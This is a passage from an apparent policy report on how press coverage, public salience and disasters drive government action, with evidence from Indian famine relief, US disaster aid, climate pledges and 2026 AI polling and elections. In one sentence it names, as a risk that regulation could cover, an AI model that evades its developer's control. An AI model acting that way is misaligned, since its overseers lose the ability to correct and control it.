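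Sen himself, writing with the economist Jean Drèze, argued that the Indian press was much better at exposing famine than chronic hunger. A famine is sudden and produces shocking pictures, but chronic undernourishment kills people steadily, so on any given day there is nothing new to report. This weakness in coverage matters for slow-moving global risks, because many of them resemble chronic hunger more than famine.

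### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, turned the argument about informed voters into a mathematical model and tested it on Indian data. In the model, a shock such as a drought strikes some of a state's vulnerable citizens, and the politician in office decides how much effort to put into helping them. Some politicians always help, some never do, and opportunists help only if it improves their chance of re-election. Vulnerable citizens vote for a politician if they learn that he or she made an effort. The share of them who learn this is

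s = βp + (1 − β)q

where β is the share whom the shock hit, p is the probability that a person hit by the shock finds out about the effort, and q is the probability that anyone else does. People who were hit can see the relief arrive, so p is larger than q. Both probabilities rise with the politician's effort, and they rise faster where the media are more active.

The opportunist chooses the effort e that maximises P × Ω − e, where P is the probability of winning the election and Ω is the value of staying in office. Active media increase effort because each unit of effort then wins more votes. An opportunist who is sure to win or sure to lose makes no effort, because it would not change the result. In this model, the press therefore influences opportunists only when there is real political competition.

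The formula also suggests why prevention is harder to reward than relief. Before a disaster, nobody has received relief, so β is zero and s equals q. Politicians then depend entirely on the media for credit, and fewer voters find out what they did.

Besley and Burgess used data on the sixteen major Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They examined how much food a state distributed when harvests fell and how much it spent on relief when floods damaged crops. Their regressions give each state and each year its own baseline, which removes permanent differences between states and changes that affected all of India. The most informative term multiplies the size of the shock by newspaper circulation. Its coefficient shows whether states responded more to the same shock in places and years with more newspaper readers.

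State governments responded more strongly to falls in food production and to floods where newspaper circulation was higher. A 10 per cent fall in food production was associated with a 1 per cent rise in public food distribution in a state with median circulation, and a 2.28 per cent rise in a state at the 75th percentile. States with higher circulation also had more generous policies in general, with 1 per cent more circulation associated with 2.4 per cent more food distribution and 5.5 per cent more relief spending. These two figures are weaker evidence for the model because they do not measure how governments responded to a food shortage or flood.

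States with many newspaper readers may also be better educated or better organised, which could explain their response to disasters. Income is unlikely to be the explanation, since it had no detectable effect on either response, although the baselines may hide long-run differences in wealth. Besley and Burgess also divided the newspapers by language and found that only circulation in languages other than English and Hindi made a difference. Those newspapers are more likely to report local events, and vulnerable local people are more likely to read them. General social development should have raised the circulation of English and Hindi newspapers too, so it is hard to think of an unmeasured factor that would produce this pattern.

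As a further check, the researchers used newspaper ownership to predict circulation. Circulation was lower in states where political parties owned more of the newspapers, perhaps because readers distrusted those papers, and higher where societies and associations owned more. The effects became larger when the researchers replaced actual circulation with the predicted figures. This method assumes that ownership influences disaster relief only through circulation. The data pass a statistical test of that assumption, but the test cannot prove it, and a state where parties own the newspapers may have worse politics in other ways.

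This is strong evidence that readership matters in a democracy with an independent press. The results also support Sen's limit on his claim, because neither food distribution nor relief spending was related to the poverty rate once the baselines were included. Besley and Burgess interpret the two policies as protection against sudden shocks rather than a remedy for lasting poverty.

### When other news crowds out a disaster

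Deadlier disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that coverage increases aid. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) solved this problem with a natural experiment. It compared the American government's response to disasters that happened during other big news stories with its response to those that happened in quiet periods, using about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The Olympic Games, for example, fill news programmes but do not affect how much help earthquake victims need.

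The competing stories reduced both coverage and relief, according to estimates quoted in the blog post *natural disasters and news media bias* (2017). When the three leading news items ran 2.4 minutes longer, a large increase, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3 points. These effects are considerable, since only about 10 per cent of all disasters were in the news and about 20 per cent received relief. A disaster during the Olympics was 5 per cent less likely to be in the news and 6 per cent less likely to receive relief. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a disaster at the busiest time for news needed six times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one at the quietest time.

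Dividing the 3-point drop in relief by the 4-point drop in coverage gives a rough estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points for disasters that might or might not have made the news. This calculation is valid only if the competing stories affected relief solely by displacing coverage. A war might also distract the officials who decide on relief, but the Olympics are much less likely to, so they provide more convincing evidence. The estimate is also of little use for the largest disasters, which make the news whatever else is happening.

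Eisensee and Strömberg therefore provide good evidence that news coverage causes a government to act, but they do not establish how. Officials may have learned from the news how bad a disaster was, or they may have feared looking indifferent to viewers who had seen it. The study also does not show that a freer press would have led to more relief, since American journalists were equally free during and after the Olympics.

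### Press freedom and climate pledges

Unlike relief, which follows harm that has already happened, a climate pledge is a promise to prevent future harm. In *Climate ambition explained*, den Elzen, Weenk and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to identify which features of a country help predict how ambitious its pledges are. They found nine indicators, and press freedom is the only one that directly describes a country's politics. The other eight are greenhouse gas emissions per person, the share of renewable energy, total emissions from sectors that are hard to clean up, emissions per person of gases other than carbon dioxide, energy intensity, income from oil and gas, income from coal, and the supply of animal protein.

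They measured ambition by the emissions per person that a country would produce from 2021 until its promised net-zero year, so the measure depends on both the promise and the country's starting emissions. Suppose emissions fall in a straight line. A country that starts at 15 tonnes per person a year and promises net zero by 2050 would emit 15 × 29 ÷ 2, or about 218 tonnes per person in total. A country that starts at 5 tonnes and promises net zero by 2070 would emit about 123 tonnes. The second country looks more ambitious, although its deadline is twenty years later. A factor that predicts ambition on this measure may therefore partly predict how much a country already emits.

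den Elzen and colleagues used the nine indicators to project a net-zero target for every country, including those without one. They concluded that Saudi Arabia, India and Indonesia could adopt more ambitious targets than they have, and that extending the projected targets to all countries would cut global emissions by a further 22 per cent. A projection of this kind is useful as a benchmark, because it compares a country's promise with what its circumstances would lead one to expect.

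Press freedom may still predict ambitious pledges without driving them, because it could be a proxy for something else, plausibly oil wealth. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' consent and often restrict the press, and they also have more to lose if the world stops burning oil. The model includes income from oil and gas, but if that figure is an imperfect measure of a country's dependence on oil, press freedom could account for the remainder. National income and state capacity could also be confounders. The fact that the model includes an indicator also doesn't show how much it contributes to the predictions, or in which direction.

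Governments' own reasons for their pledges suggest another explanation for the link between press freedom and climate ambition. *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges* uses interviews to identify six objectives that countries pursue. Some, such as attracting climate finance or gaining status, make pledges more ambitious. The wish to remain credible makes pledges less ambitious, and an exploratory analysis in the paper indicates that undemocratic governments give credibility more priority. Since undemocratic countries usually have a less free press, press freedom would help to predict ambition even if journalists had no influence on climate targets.

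Cautious governments may also keep more of their promises. *How will we reach the Paris climate goal?* (den Elzen, 2025) describes an assessment of whether net-zero targets in 35 countries were legally binding, had a credible plan and were supported by existing policies that would reduce emissions. The European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand scored well, but the researchers had less confidence in 90 per cent of the countries. An indicator of ambitious promises may therefore be a poor guide to action. To show that press freedom drives climate policy, researchers would need a natural experiment in which press freedom changed for reasons unrelated to climate.

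### Slow risks and hidden risks

If news follows events, a free press might help with earthquakes and do almost nothing for risks that build up gradually. Fetzer and Garg (2025) provide evidence for this objection from 135 million articles published by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They measured how much foreign coverage rose after a disaster. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received far more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. The number of deaths also strongly influenced coverage. Climate change makes several of the neglected disasters more frequent or more severe, so readers get a distorted picture of its effects.

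Slow risks often get news coverage because somebody has created an event, such as a conference or a film. *Learning from climate change news* summarises an earlier study by Holt and Barkemeyer of 112 newspapers in 39 countries between 1990 and 2008. Coverage of sustainability peaked around the international conferences in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, Kyoto in 1997 and Johannesburg in 2002. Coverage of climate change rose sharply after 2007, and Holt and Barkemeyer linked changes in coverage to events such as the release of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. Coverage also differed greatly between countries. Australian coverage was up to five times the global average, while American coverage declined over the period.

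These peaks show that journalists will cover a slow risk if they have an occasion to. They also make it harder to tell whether coverage causes policy. Governments organise the conferences, so a country that takes climate change seriously may produce more climate news. A researcher who finds that coverage and policy rise together could easily conclude that newspapers caused a decision ministers had already made.

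Fear of blame may discourage governments from responding to slow risks. Grossman (2024), in *No relief*, asks why some leaders refuse foreign aid after disasters. She argues that asking for help with a drought makes a leader look incompetent because it reveals a failure to prepare, while asking for help with an earthquake does not, since nobody could have stopped it. Her argument concerns how leaders look to powerful donor countries, but it could also apply to voters. If people will blame a government for ignoring a growing problem, the government may prefer to hide it, much as Soviet officials at first concealed the Chernobyl nuclear accident. A free press reduces this temptation only if journalists are likely to uncover the problem anyway.

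Defenders of the press can reply that investigative reporters do not have to wait for a disaster. They can uncover harm that a company or government has kept secret, and their story then becomes the event that other newspapers report. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives two examples involving algorithms. One is the child benefit scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The other is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will commit further crimes.

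The reply is convincing for hidden harm that is already happening. It is less convincing for harm that has not started, because there are no victims to interview and the only evidence is forecasts and test results that experts may dispute. Also, when reporters look for a danger and miss it, they publish nothing about it, so we cannot use the successful investigations to estimate what share of hidden risks the press finds.

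### What reporters can learn about AI companies

Both of those investigations concerned algorithms that public authorities used on identifiable people. Those people could describe what had happened to them, and reporters could request official records. An unreleased AI model has no such witnesses, and freedom-of-information laws generally apply to governments rather than private companies. For anything a frontier laboratory doesn't publish, reporters therefore depend heavily on what its employees are willing to tell them.

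Employees have sometimes had strong reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements. This shows that reporters can uncover what an AI company would rather keep private and cause it to change course, although the response here came from a company rather than a government.

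Whistleblower laws now protect some of these employees, but mostly when they report to authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects employees of frontier model developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate or correct the problem. These provisions do not protect engineers on other teams, or safety researchers who speak to a newspaper.

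The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive protects public disclosures mainly when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or when there is reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. This gives the press a larger role than it has in California. However, the protection depends on an infringement, so it offers less to someone worried about a danger that no rule forbids, and most frontier developers employ most of their staff outside Europe.

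Both laws help information reach the government without passing through a newspaper. If they work well, officials will not need journalists to tell them what is going on, so this benefit of a free press will matter less for AI. Journalists would still matter for informing voters and for exposing regulators who failed to act on warnings.

### How newspapers cover AI

Allaham and colleagues also examined news coverage of AI. They started with more than 1.2 million English-language articles published online between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only those from established national news outlets whose political leaning had been rated, then lost most of these to paywalls and dead links. This left 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries, and they used a language model to find and summarise the negative effects of AI described in them.

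The articles dealt most often with societal risks, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety risks and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth of six, ahead of environmental risks. The balance varied with the outlet's political leaning. A government that took its priorities from these newspapers would address AI's present effects well before its worst possible ones. That order may be sensible, but it fits the expectation that news favours harms that have already occurred. The articles predate the AI incidents of 2026, several of which became public because the companies involved disclosed them.

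The restriction to English is a serious limitation for studying government responses. In India, newspapers in regional languages made a difference to disaster relief, but English-language newspapers had no detectable effect. The English-language press in many of the 27 countries may similarly have a small and unusual readership. A study of what influences AI policy in Japan or Brazil would need to cover the newspapers that most voters there read.

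### Does the finding transfer?

News coverage increases relief after disasters, and in India the effect was stronger where more people read local newspapers. There is no comparable evidence that coverage leads governments to take precautions against something that has not yet happened.

AI meets some of the conditions of the Indian model. Journalists in the United States can publish what they learn about AI companies, whereas in China the state controls the press. However, the model also requires voters to be able to tell whether a politician made an effort. Voters can see whether food arrived after a flood, but they will find it much harder to judge whether a safety test for an AI system was adequate, particularly if experts disagree.

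Politics may also weaken the effect. Allaham and colleagues point out that an issue becomes politicised when positions on it diverge, coverage is intense and the public considers it relevant. If left-leaning and right-leaning outlets come to emphasise different dangers from AI, ministers may fear criticism only from newspapers their supporters do not read. News organisations also have commercial interests in AI. Some sell their articles to AI companies as training material and others are suing those companies, which could bias their reporting in either direction.

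The responses differ too. A government can pay disaster relief within days and then stop. The closest equivalent for AI would be an emergency measure after an incident, such as restricting a model that had caused damage, and the evidence from disasters gives some reason to expect that coverage would matter there. For a permanent law on testing unreleased models, the nearest evidence is the climate findings on press freedom, which concern promises and show only a correlation.

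Researchers could in principle copy the Olympic experiment by comparing how often governments respond to AI incidents that become public on busy and quiet news days. If governments responded to 20 per cent of incidents, the study would need about 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.03², or roughly 2,800, incidents in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference.

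## Public salience

Public salience is how important people think an issue is relative to other issues. News coverage can raise it, but people can read about an issue every day and still care more about their rent. Salience differs from concern, which is how worried people are, and from policy support, which is whether they favour a particular measure. For example, someone may worry about AI and want strict rules for it, but decide how to vote based only on food prices.

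EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports two American polls that show a large gap between support for AI safety standards and the importance of AI to voters. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 86 per cent of adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. In October, AP-NORC found that 35 per cent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote in the midterm elections, compared with 85 per cent for the economy. The polls sampled different people, but together they suggest that roughly 51 per cent of adults wanted safety standards without counting AI among their most important issues, even if everyone who did count it wanted the standards too.

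The gap between concern and salience also appears within a single survey. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships, yet they ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

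Politicians who want to be re-elected have little reason to act on an opinion that won't change anyone's vote. Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer (2021), in *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?*, argue that public opinion determines which way a government moves, while salience strengthens or weakens its incentive to move. If they are right, high salience can also work against a policy. An unpopular carbon tax may survive if few people notice it, but may not if it becomes the main subject of an election.

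### Why attention fades

In a 1972 essay on American environmentalism, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts and interest groups know about a problem but the public pays little attention. Dramatic events then alarm people, who are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Next, they realise how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue usually replaces the problem in public attention. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments created when interest was high often survive.

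Downs expected public attention to a problem to rise and then fade when the problem hurts a minority much more than everyone else, when its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when it is not exciting enough to hold an audience. AI arguably meets the first two conditions, since many people use it and few have yet suffered serious harm from it. It does not clearly meet the third, because AI companies keep producing dramatic news.

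The cycle is a useful description but hard to test, because Downs did not specify how long each stage should last. Climate change does not fit the cycle neatly. According to Schaffer and colleagues, its salience rose from low to high over about 25 years.

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed a different reason for demand to fall, which is that the government has acted. In the simplest form of his thermostat model, from 1995,

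D = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have, and D is their demand for more. Suppose people want AI rules with a strictness of 7 out of 10, and the current rules are at 3. Demand is then 4. If the government raises strictness to 6, demand falls to 1, although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be. If it goes up to 8, demand becomes −1, and people want the rules relaxed.

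In Downs's cycle, a government that does nothing can wait for the public to lose interest, whereas in the thermostat model, public demand for action stays high until policy changes or people come to want less of it.

Some evidence from environmental policy supports the thermostat. Schaffer and colleagues cite a 2005 study of American states by Johnson and others, which found this kind of adjustment only where policy had improved the environment. People may have to notice results before they stop asking for more. Support for climate action in Italian newspapers dropped suddenly in 2008, after the government had adopted many policies in 2007. This is weak evidence because it covers one country in one year, especially since a financial crisis was under way.

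Under this model, survey questions about whether the government should do more can make responsive governments look unresponsive, because they measure D, not P*. If every government gave its people exactly what they wanted, D would be zero everywhere, and researchers would find no correlation between demand and policy.

### Whether climate policy follows opinion

There are almost no polls on climate policy from around the year 2000, according to SNSF's *Public opinion drives climate policy*, a summary from the Swiss research funder that supported the work of Schaffer and colleagues. They therefore estimated opinion from newspapers. They studied two papers in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain) from 1995 to 2010. Their measure of salience was the share of all articles that covered climate change. To measure opinion, they collected claims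 for and against climate action and calculated

opinion = (claims for − claims against) ÷ all claims

A score of 1 means every claim favoured action, and 0 means the two sides were equal. The researchers then compared salience and opinion with the number of national climate policies each government adopted per year, which ranged from 0 to 16.

In the basic model, a shift from equal numbers of claims for and against to claims only in favour was associated with about 4.5 more new policies in a year. Such a large shift is unrealistic. A shift from 60 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against to 70 and 30 is a fifth as large, so the model would predict about 0.9 more policies. Salience on its own had a less consistent relationship with policy. Cabinets made up entirely of left-wing parties adopted about four more policies a year than cabinets with no left-wing parties.

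The researchers also divided climate policy into six targets, such as renewable energy, public transport and buildings, and matched claims about each target with policies on it. Governments adopted more policies on a target when claims about it became more favourable, especially if newspapers also covered it more. This is a harder test, because a general rise in environmental concern would not explain why a government acted on buildings but not on transport.

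To guard against the possibility that governments were shaping the opinion they seemed to follow, Schaffer and colleagues excluded statements by members of the government and claims about policies already in force. They also used the previous year's opinion as well as the change since then. But the change covers the same year as the new policies. A government preparing a law can prompt supporters and opponents to speak up before adopting it, and the researchers would then count those claims as a cause of the law.

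The claims also came largely from people and organisations with access to newspapers. One claim in favour came from the American National Academies, and one against came from a coalition that included businesses near a planned wind farm. Schaffer and colleagues reply that policymakers often judge public opinion from the news. That is a fair defence if the question is what politicians respond to, but it doesn't establish whether they respond to ordinary voters or organised groups.

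The study's basic models also explain much less of the variation within countries over time (3 to 13 per cent) than of the variation between countries (65 to 78 per cent). With six countries, a few permanent national differences could explain much of the result. The findings make it plausible that opinion influences climate policy, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Climate pledges and willingness to pay

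*Are National Climate Change Mitigation Pledges Shaped by Citizens' Climate Action Preferences?* (Welsch, 2024) compares 123 countries' pledged changes in emissions per person between 2019 and 2030 with survey data on the share of citizens who would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. The pledges ranged from a 67 per cent cut in Iceland to a 48 per cent increase in Nicaragua. On average, 70 per cent of citizens were willing to contribute.

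Countries where a larger share of citizens were willing to contribute made weaker pledges, with each additional percentage point associated with a pledge about half a point lower. This relationship disappeared once Welsch accounted for temperature and either income or emissions. People in hot, poor countries were more willing to contribute, while cold, rich countries with high emissions promised larger cuts. Welsch suggests that governments may be following principles of international fairness, under which rich countries and heavy polluters should do more. Poor countries may also pledge less because they expect their economies to grow, which makes any cut from 2019 levels harder to promise.

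Welsch found that pledges and willingness are "not significantly related", but his estimates are too imprecise to rule out a relationship. With income and temperature in the model, a country where the share of willing citizens is 10 points higher could have a pledge anywhere from about 3 points weaker to 5 points stronger. When he instead used the share of citizens who thought their government should do more, the range was from about 2.5 points weaker to 9.5 points stronger, which includes effects larger than the average pledge of 5.8 per cent. This second question is also subject to the problem described in the thermostat model, and because an average of 88 per cent answered yes, it does little to distinguish countries.

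Welsch also could not observe whether governments changed their pledges after their citizens changed their minds, because he used pledges submitted by November 2021 and a survey from 2021 and 2022. A public might strongly influence its government over time even if a comparison at a single moment does not show it.

Welsch's results are compatible with those of Schaffer and colleagues, because he studied pledges and they studied adopted policies, which voters are more likely to notice. Also, neither of Welsch's questions measured salience. If governments respond mainly to opinions on issues voters consider important, widespread willingness to help might have little effect on its own.

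Governments can also influence opinion. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the October 2026 poll covered in the article, 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 40 per cent of Democrats. Republicans may have taken their view from the president, or he may have adopted a view his voters already held. Interviewing the same people before and after a leader changes position would help distinguish between these explanations.

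Policy may also provoke a backlash. Welsch found that people in the European Union and the United Kingdom were less satisfied with democracy where climate pledges were high relative to citizens' willingness to contribute. He suggests that ambitious targets might strengthen populist parties that oppose climate policy, although his data show only an association.

### What people want from AI policy

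For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Because people who agree that AI needs regulation may disagree about what kind, the survey included a conjoint experiment to test which features of regulation they value. Each respondent was shown pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and had to choose between them. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

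People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This effect was about four times that of either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. Overall, people preferred international to national rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. This suggests that public opinion may not push the two leading AI powers towards a treaty.

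Because the features varied at random, the experiment shows that they affected people's choices, but not that governments will follow these preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation, companies and national freedom of action, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. This mismatch could arise if most voters support regulation but decide their vote on other issues.

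In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which arguments might make AI more important to people. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

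Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did very well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers attribute its low scores partly to people's reluctance to think about death and partly to their lack of personal experience to relate it to.

The sample was large enough for each message to appear about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). A more serious problem is that each theme had only three messages, which may not represent it. One message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about average. The researchers also chose the messages themselves, and they work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI risk.

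The test also measured which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone then signed a petition or contacted a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

More recent polls are somewhat less discouraging about severe risks. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want their government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, about the same share as want it to protect workers. This may differ from the message test result because people can call both goals important in a poll. Events in the year between the surveys may also have changed people's minds. Keeping AI under human control is also a much less alarming phrase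 than human extinction.

### From everyday harms to catastrophic risks

Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigners raise the salience of AI by focusing on its effects on jobs and children, to create demand for policies that also reduce its most severe risks. The climate findings on separate policy targets give a reason to doubt this, because governments responded to calls for renewable energy with renewable energy policies. By analogy, parents' worries about chatbots would lead to age limits, and workers' worries about jobs would lead to retraining schemes. Neither policy would require a company to test whether its most capable model could help someone make a biological weapon.

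The thermostat model suggests that such policies might even reduce demand for other policies. Suppose people want the government to "do something about AI" and do not distinguish between its risks. A law on chatbots for children would partly satisfy them, and politicians would have less reason to pass a more expensive law on frontier models. If people do distinguish between the risks, the chatbot law would not change demand for frontier regulation.

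One argument for the proposal is that some measures help with both kinds of harm. Legal liability, incident reporting and independent testing could all cover a chatbot that encourages suicide as well as a model that evades its developer's control. A regulator set up to protect children would also employ people who understand AI, and could later take on other risks. Schaffer and colleagues offer some support for this idea, finding that countries with more policies on a given target tended to adopt further policies on it. But lasting features of a country could have caused both its earlier and later policies, and the finding covers only further policies on the same target.

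Search data give the proposal limited support. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, people in the US and elsewhere rarely searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. These stories seem to have made people curious about regulation in general. Campaigners would still need to get provisions on severe risks into the laws that follow, since there is little reason to expect legislators to add them without pressure.

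Catastrophic risks can sometimes mobilise people. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite *The Day After*, a 1983 American film about nuclear war, as a success. They argue that its audience could draw on images of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War. On that view, people resist dangers they cannot picture more than they resist the subject of mass death.

### What followed the release of ChatGPT

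Public attention to AI rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and several governments acted within a year. Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and Chinese rules on generative AI took effect that August. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the US government. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, around the time the first national AI safety institutes appeared. European legislators were meanwhile adding rules on general-purpose models to the AI Act.

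More attention did not make AI a leading public concern. People surveyed in five countries still ranked it below many other problems in June 2025, more than two years after the release. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero throughout 2023. Searches are an imperfect measure of salience, but together with the survey they suggest that governments acted without much pressure from voters. China's leaders, who do not face competitive elections, were among the first to adopt rules.

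A better explanation is that ChatGPT changed officials' priorities. They could try the system themselves, and prominent scientists and company executives were publicly warning them about it. The release may have opened what the political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window, a brief opportunity for proposals already in circulation. Public interest could still have helped by making AI an attractive subject for ministers, but we can't tell from these events how much.

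The United States then reversed course when Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Polls had shown no collapse in concern, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people were still worried about losing control of AI. The change of president explains the reversal much better than any change in public opinion. The reversal also shows that a policy officials adopt without strong public demand may have few defenders when a new government wants to drop it.

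### AI as an election issue

By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become a more common subject in American politics, but not a leading one. In the AP-NORC poll in which 35 per cent of voters chose AI as an issue, 69 per cent chose health care and 64 per cent chose the war with Iran. Voters could choose several issues, so the poll does not show how many considered AI the most important. When exit pollsters asked for the single most important issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

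Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers running AI, attracted more attention than AI models. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported in September that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the past year. Gallup found that 30 per cent of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, and large majorities opposed having one in their community. The CBS figure is higher partly because "major factor" is a lower standard than "extremely important".

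Opposition to data centres resembles the everyday concerns in the message test because people can see the buildings and worry about local resources. It might slow frontier AI by making computing power harder to obtain. But companies can build elsewhere, and a local ban sets no safety standard for the models they train. A politician can also satisfy voters who oppose data centres without having a position on catastrophic risk.

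Some politicians evidently thought the issue would win votes. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres a main issue in their campaigns. Their victories do not show that the issue decided either race, because both are Democrats and ran when only 38 per cent of voters approved of the Republican president, according to early exit polls. Candidates who expect to win may also choose popular issues that gain them few extra votes.

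Voters also had trouble using the election to express a view on AI regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, and that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But few thought either party was better at dealing with AI, and industry-backed campaign groups have been supporting candidates who oppose regulation. Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

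## Disasters and discoveries as triggers for action

A triggering event is a disaster, near-disaster or discovery that suddenly draws attention to a risk. Examples include the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 and the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer, which British scientists reported in 1985. Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to take severe risks seriously only after such an event, which they often call a "warning shot". *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* uses the broader term "risk awareness moment" for a point after which concern is high enough to make extreme measures possible, whatever caused that concern.

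### Kingdon's policy windows

The best-known explanation of why some problems lead to new policy comes from John Kingdon, whose 1984 book drew on interviews with people in American health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, many conditions compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, officials, academics and campaigners develop proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the strength of interest groups and changes in who holds office. Policy is most likely to change when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. He thought this policy window rarely stays open for long.

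Someone has to use the policy window that a disaster or discovery opens. Kingdon calls these people "policy entrepreneurs". They promote a proposal for years and attach it to whatever problem is getting attention. An oil spill, for instance, may allow a senator to revive a stalled bill on tanker safety. In this model, an event improves the chances of existing proposals rather than creating new ones, and those proposals may not suit the problem.

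The model is easy to apply with hindsight, because once a law has passed, a researcher can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some political support. Another difficulty, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), is that many policies stay the same for years although the conditions that might change them keep shifting. The paper cites Baumgartner and Jones, who argued in 1993 that stable policies often rest on a "policy monopoly", in which one group controls how people define an issue and who takes part in decisions about it. On that view, an event matters most if it breaks the group's control.

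### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997, the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed it so that researchers could test it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his definition as the standard one in disaster research. It covers events that are sudden and relatively rare, that harm a particular area or community or reveal the possibility of such harm in future, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract.

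*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), which used natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples, found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated discussion in their policy area. Interest groups then often tried to expand or contain the issue. After an oil spill, for example, environmentalists have reason to blame the whole industry, while the industry has reason to blame one ship's captain. An event can therefore mobilise opponents of a policy as well as its supporters.

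Attention does not reliably lead to new laws. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings dominate the American agenda but seldom change policy, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. They cite research suggesting that policy windows usually open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. They also warn that a new law may only add money to existing programmes without correcting the failure the disaster revealed.

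The narrower definition leaves out some important cases. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it spread over months and experts had expected a pandemic. The ozone hole does not fit well either, since scientists found it in years of measurements and it threatened people everywhere. Birkland (2018) maintains that Kingdon's original version was too broad. A narrower definition makes the idea easier to test, but what researchers learn from earthquakes and oil spills may not apply to discoveries.

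### Three nuclear accidents

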